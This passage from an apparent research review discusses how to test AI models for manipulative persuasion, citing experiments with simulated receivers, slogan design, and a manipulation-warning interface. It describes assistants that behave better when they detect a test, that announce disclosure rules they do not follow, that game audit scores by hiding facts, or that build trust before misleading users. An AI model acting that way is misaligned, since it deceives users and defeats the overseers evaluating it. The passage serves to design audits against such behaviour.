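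Cheng and You define the largest gain the theory allows, but their main results measure movement from the receiver's starting position. The results therefore show which senders were more persuasive, but not how close any came to that maximum. The senders' gains roughly matched one prediction of the theory, as they were larger when the receiver already had medium or high confidence in the claim.

Neither project settles how a chatbot could convince a user that it follows a particular disclosure rule. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the sender describes its own honesty within the message. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance that he is lying about it. The buyer can then work out how much to trust his praise. In one version the sender shows the calculation, and in another it makes the same argument in everyday language.

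When GPT-5 had all the relevant numbers, simulated receivers accepted its proposal 98% of the time with the calculation, 86% with the everyday version, and 63% with a simple appeal. When GPT-5 had to estimate the numbers itself, the everyday version did best, at 96%.

Nothing made the sender follow the rule it announced, and it chose the stated probabilities to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also tried replacing the calculation with a wrong or irrelevant one. With receivers that knew about Bayesian persuasion, the correct calculation succeeded 80% of the time, the irrelevant one 75% and the wrong one 56%. Much of the effect apparently came from the message looking mathematical. Before giving an assistant credit for describing its own rule, an evaluator should check the description against what the assistant tells other users.

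Wording can change beliefs even when the disclosure rule stays the same. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) studied an imaginary clothing brand that chooses a slogan and a rule for which products to discount. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote slogans, and GPT-5.2 estimated what shoppers would believe after reading each. A standard algorithm then calculated the most profitable discount rule for those beliefs. Both models produced slogans that scored better with the target shoppers than the real brand's text they started from.

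Dütting and colleagues proved that if the disclosure rule is fixed, a slight change in belief can cause a jump in the sender's payoff. In the insurance example, buyers are only just willing to buy under the 3/7 rule, so a slogan that lowered their prior from 30% to 29% would end all sales. An audit that records which facts an assistant reveals must therefore also test its exact wording, and repeat the test whenever the company changes that wording.

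### What simulated users cannot show

The choice of receiver can matter more than the choice of sender. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points and Mistral-7B by 1.48, a much larger gap than Cheng and You found between any two senders. A receiver's instructions also matter. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-5 to underreact to evidence, the first-round gap between the prosecution's order and the defence's fell from 65 points to 24. We can't tell from a simulation which of these figures is closest to the effect on people.

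Testing receivers against theory only partly helps. In *Information Bargaining*, only two of five models matched theoretical predictions well enough to serve as players. But a receiver that passes such a test reasons as the theory predicts, and manipulation often works on people because they don't reason that way. Cheng and colleagues instead fitted a model of belief updating to the verdicts in real court sessions. With stronger language models, its simulations matched the verdicts roughly 5% to 9% more often than simulations based on a description of the judge's character. This is a better approach, though verdicts from past centuries are weak evidence of how a worried customer would respond to an assistant.

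Simulated receivers also vary less than people. Dütting and colleagues asked 55 people to compare pairs of product descriptions from the target shopper's point of view, then checked their models' estimates against these judgements. GPT-5.2's answers were close to the human average but less spread out. An assistant that harms only an unusually trusting minority might look safe in such a simulation.

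Models and people may also prefer different messages. When He and colleagues asked 25 AI researchers to compare messages, the researchers liked the everyday version best, while AI judges tended to prefer the one with calculations. The researchers were rating messages rather than making a decision of their own, so their ratings don't show which version would persuade more people. Simulated users are most useful for cheaply finding suspicious behaviour that testers can then examine in a trial with people.

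### What the test could miss

Small effects are expensive to detect. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference between 60% and 50% of people buying takes about 390 people per group, and between 60% and 55% takes about 1,500. Participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* earned $14 an hour for a half-hour study. At that rate, four groups would cost about $11,000 for the larger difference and $43,000 for the smaller one, before fees, staff and any retraining. A large company could afford that, but not for every product after every update.

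A trial that lasts one afternoon can't detect an assistant that gives good advice for months so that users will trust its later sales pitch. Testers could introduce the insurance policy in the first week for some users and after six months of ordinary help for others. If the shortfall is larger after six months, trust is making users easier to mislead, whether or not anyone planned it. Slow changes in users' values would be harder to detect, because there may be no correct decision to compare users' choices with.

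Many political and personal questions have no agreed right answer, so testers can't use the shortfall or the Brier score for them. They can still use the goal effect and the slant score to check whether an assistant changes its arguments when its stake changes. For opinions, Wu and colleagues had the AI support the participant's initial view half the time and oppose it the other half. A similar balance would help testers separate an assistant's own slant from its tendency to agree with people. Someone must still decide which considerations a balanced account should include.

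**Models that recognise tests.** An assistant may behave better if its instructions or the user's questions suggest that it is being tested. The reversed group is especially likely to look like a test, since few companies pay an assistant to prevent sales. Testers can run the other groups within the live product, with users' consent, and build test questions from real conversations. They can also compare the slant score in the test with the score in ordinary use. If the assistant leaves out sick pay more often with ordinary customers, the test result is too favourable.

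A varied set of simulated users built to test an assistant could also make it better at persuading, because any score can become a training target. When Cheng and You rewarded a small model for its persuasion gains, its average three-round gain rose from 0.21 points to 0.38, and it also became more persuasive to receivers it hadn't trained with. Cheng and colleagues found that senders trained on a mixture of simulated decision-makers were 2.5% to 12% more effective than those trained only on Bayesian ones.

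An assistant trained to lower its slant score may likewise learn to mention the sick pay where nobody will notice it. Testers can keep some tests out of training, and they can make this tactic less rewarding by asking participants what they now know about their sick pay, instead of only checking whether the assistant mentioned it.

### Showing users the tactics

A company or regulator could also give users a tool that points out manipulation during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested one with 488 Americans, who all talked to an assistant with a harmful hidden aim. After the assistant's third reply, about half the participants saw a warning that it might be manipulative. The interface then labelled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, its possible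 effect on them and the hidden aim it might serve.

Beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the assistant's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Users with the interface also trusted the assistant's intentions less, though their willingness to follow its advice fell less sharply. They disputed its arguments in 28% of their messages and challenged its motives in under 5%. The study can't show which part of the interface helped, or whether the protection would last beyond one session.

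The interface also received information it wouldn't have in normal use, because the assistant wrote down its chosen tactic and aim before each reply. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two people agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. A company that controls its assistant might be able to supply this information, but an independent tool would have to work from the conversation.

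The study had no honest assistant for comparison, so some of the interface's benefit may come from making people suspicious of any advice. Testers could check this by adding the interface for half of group A and half of group F. The increase in correct decisions in group A would measure how much the interface protects people, and any decrease in group F, where the advice is good, would measure the harm from false alarms.
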